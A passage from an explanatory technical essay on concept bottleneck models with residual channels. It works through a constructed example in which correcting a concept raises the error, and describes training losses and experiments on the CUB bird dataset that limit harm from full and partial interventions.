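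Espinosa Zarlenga replies that "interpretability" has no agreed, measurable definition, so claims that leakage reduces it cannot be falsified. He adds that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

The second point confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining a model's prediction. An independent model's scores may not explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they completely determine the model's prediction, which anyone with the scores and weights can recompute. To recompute the hybrid's prediction, a user would also need 500 unnamed numbers. On falsifiability, the sidechannel independence score is a measurable criterion that a model can fail. The CUB test addresses interpretation only through concept accuracy, interventions and the ranking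 of weights, none of which measures how much the prediction depends on the residual.

The safety objection matters most for medical and other high-risk uses, where Parisini and colleagues consider concept models promising. The leakage poisoning that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found can persist even after an expert corrects every concept. A residual can also pick up a shortcut, such as the scenery behind a bird or the gender of a person, which would not be visible in any displayed score. A strict bottleneck gives shortcuts fewer ways to affect the predicted class, though it does not rule them out.

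Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these concerns are legitimate and does not try to refute them. He regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. His main test uses ordinary CUB photographs, so it provides no evidence on safety.

### A correction that makes the error larger

Four months later, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harmful interventions. They define intervention harm as the increase in average task loss when someone replaces predicted concepts with their true values and keeps the residual fixed. A negative value means the corrections helped.

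Their proof constructs a small artificial task, which can be told in terms of a bird. Let C be 1 if the wing is red and U be 1 if the tail is forked. Both are fair coin tosses, independent of each other. Only the wing colour is on the concept list. The model has to predict a number:

Y = C + 3U

The model gets the wing colour wrong with probability p, and its prediction is Ĉ. Its residual does not store the tail shape directly. It stores whether the tail value differs from the predicted wing value:

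Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are equal. The label predictor reverses this code to recover the tail, and calculates

f(c, z) = c + 3(c ⊕ z)

Suppose the wing is red and the tail is forked, so Y is 4, but the model misses the red wing. The predicted wing value is then 0, and the residual is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1.

| | Wing value | Residual | Tail value recovered | Prediction | Error |
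|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |

The correction fixes the wing but spoils the tail, because the residual was encoded relative to the wrong wing value. This happens for every bird whose wing colour the model gets wrong. With p = 0.1, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

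Localisation holds exactly. The true wing colour carries 1 bit about Y, since each value of Y occurs with only one wing colour. The predicted wing colour also adds 1 bit about Y once the residual is known, because it is independent of the residual but fully determined by Y and the residual together.

Sufficiency holds only approximately. Given the true wing colour, the image provides the remaining 1 bit of information, the tail shape. The residual provides less, because the person does not know whether the model mispredicted the wing. The shortfall is the uncertainty about that error, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of a misprediction. It is 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 but only 0.01 bits at p = 0.001.

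Replacing the 3 in the task with b makes the harm (b² − 1)p. Reducing p brings the residual arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and increasing b then makes the harm arbitrarily large. For example, at p = 0.001 and b = 100, the average squared error rises from 0.001 to 10.

The harm is unlimited only if error is measured by its size. The correction leaves the model wrong about the same birds, so the share of wrong predictions stays at p. In a task like species recognition, where a prediction is either right or wrong, the correction in this construction would be useless but not harmful.

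It also shows a weakness in using the two conditions as a test, since a safe residual can miss them by as much as a harmful one. A residual that stored the tail shape directly, Z = U, would make corrections safe, because the label predictor could use c + 3z and correcting the wing would remove the whole error. This residual is exactly sufficient, but the predicted wing colour carries less information than the true one, so localisation falls short by 0.47 bits at p = 0.1. The harmful residual falls short on sufficiency by the same amount.

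Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the representations can guarantee useful interventions, because the result also depends on the label predictor. The proof goes further because the label predictor in its construction is the best one for the inputs it receives in ordinary use, apart from rounding its outputs to possible values of Y. The full-intervention loss would help here, since it is lower for the residual that stores the tail directly.

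### Correcting only some of the concepts

The full-intervention loss measures only the case where every listed concept is correct. A user with 50 or 100 concepts will usually correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish the harm of a full intervention from that of a partial one, which leaves some concept predictions unchanged.

A partial intervention can do harm even if a full one does none. Suppose a label predictor adds 2 to a species' total for "black head" and subtracts 2 for "black back". If a bird of that species has both features but the model misses both, the two mistakes cancel out. Correcting only the back lowers the right species' total by 2 and may make a correct prediction wrong. Correcting the head as well restores the total. The full-intervention loss doesn't measure this harm because it is computed only with every concept corrected.

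Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss to deal with such cases. During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct, S, and one further concept, i. The penalty is

max(0, task loss with S and i corrected − task loss with S corrected)

The penalty is 0.2 if the extra correction raises the task loss from 0.5 to 0.7, and 0 if it lowers the loss to 0.3. The method samples five of these correction steps for each batch of images. The penalty adjusts the residual and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately.

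The first tests used artificial data with five listed concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones, and covered all 120 orders in which the listed concepts could be corrected. Without either loss, 84% of the orders included a harmful state. The full-intervention loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective at preventing harm from full correction. Harm after full correction grew as the hidden concepts became more important to the task.

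To test real photographs, they used the crowdworkers' image-level marks on CUB. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts that differed in how much they revealed about the species, and trained three hybrids with 32 residual units on each list. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198.

| | Full-intervention loss | Both losses |
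|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |

Task accuracy was about the same as that of the hybrid with neither loss (77.9%). Concept predictions were somewhat worse than that hybrid's, which had a mean squared error of 0.141. The harm was greater for the less informative lists, as it was with the artificial data.

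The share of harmful orders makes the problem look larger than it was. Verghese and colleagues counted an order as harmful if the average task loss exceeded its starting value by more than 0.00000001 at any point. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to a drop in the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. These losses are averages over all test images, so predictions for individual birds could still have worsened much more.

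The corrections also helped very little. With the full-intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average task loss by only 0.0019. This hybrid seems to make little use of its concepts, much like the models that Zabounidis and colleagues trained on the same kind of noisy labels. A label predictor that ignored the concept scores would have no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of 0. A low value is therefore reassuring only if another test, such as replacing the concepts with random ones, shows that the model depends on its concepts.

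Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that people would not choose corrections in random order. Some intermediate states are also implausible, such as one in which "black head" has been corrected but a contradictory prediction for a closely related concept has not. Training on the corrections users are likely to make might work better.

### Updating the residual after a correction

In the artificial example, the damage occurs because the residual stays fixed while the concept changes. Marcou and colleagues let the residual change too. They extend the stochastic model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues so that its normal distribution covers the logits of the residual units as well as those of the concepts. The model then draws a 0 or 1 for each concept and unit. When someone corrects a concept, the expected value of a residual logit moves from μᵣ to

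μᵣ + (σᵣ꜀/σ꜀²)(ℓ − μ꜀)

Here μ꜀ and σ꜀² are the mean and variance of the concept's logit, σᵣ꜀ is its covariance with the residual logit, and ℓ is the corrected value of the concept's logit. Suppose the concept's logit has a mean of −1, a variance of 2 and a covariance of −1 with the residual logit, and the correction sets the concept's logit to 3. A residual logit of 1 then changes by −0.5 × 4 = −2, to −1. The probability that the residual unit is 1 falls from roughly 0.73 to 0.27.

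Such an update could in principle repair the wing-and-tail example, where correcting the wing value should flip the residual. The covariance would have to be positive for birds without a forked tail and negative for birds with one. The model allows this because it computes the covariance separately for each image.

With 20 residual units and the full-intervention loss, the model identified 68.2% of birds on the 22-concept version of CUB. Without the residual, the same kind of model reached 49.0%, and a concept embedding model reached 64.8%. With every concept corrected, the residual model's accuracy was above 90%, compared with 85% for a linear classifier given only the true concepts, so the residual was still contributing useful information. The embedding model was slightly more accurate than the residual model when every concept was corrected, but less accurate after only a few corrections.

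The full-intervention loss was still necessary with the update. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 units and left that loss out, correcting concepts hardly changed the accuracy. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about equally well with 20 units and with 500. They note that a concept and a residual unit can be closely related across the dataset but have little covariance for any single image, so a correction barely moves the residual. They averaged their results over randomly chosen corrections, so the results do not show whether updating the residual prevents the partial harm that Verghese and colleagues found.
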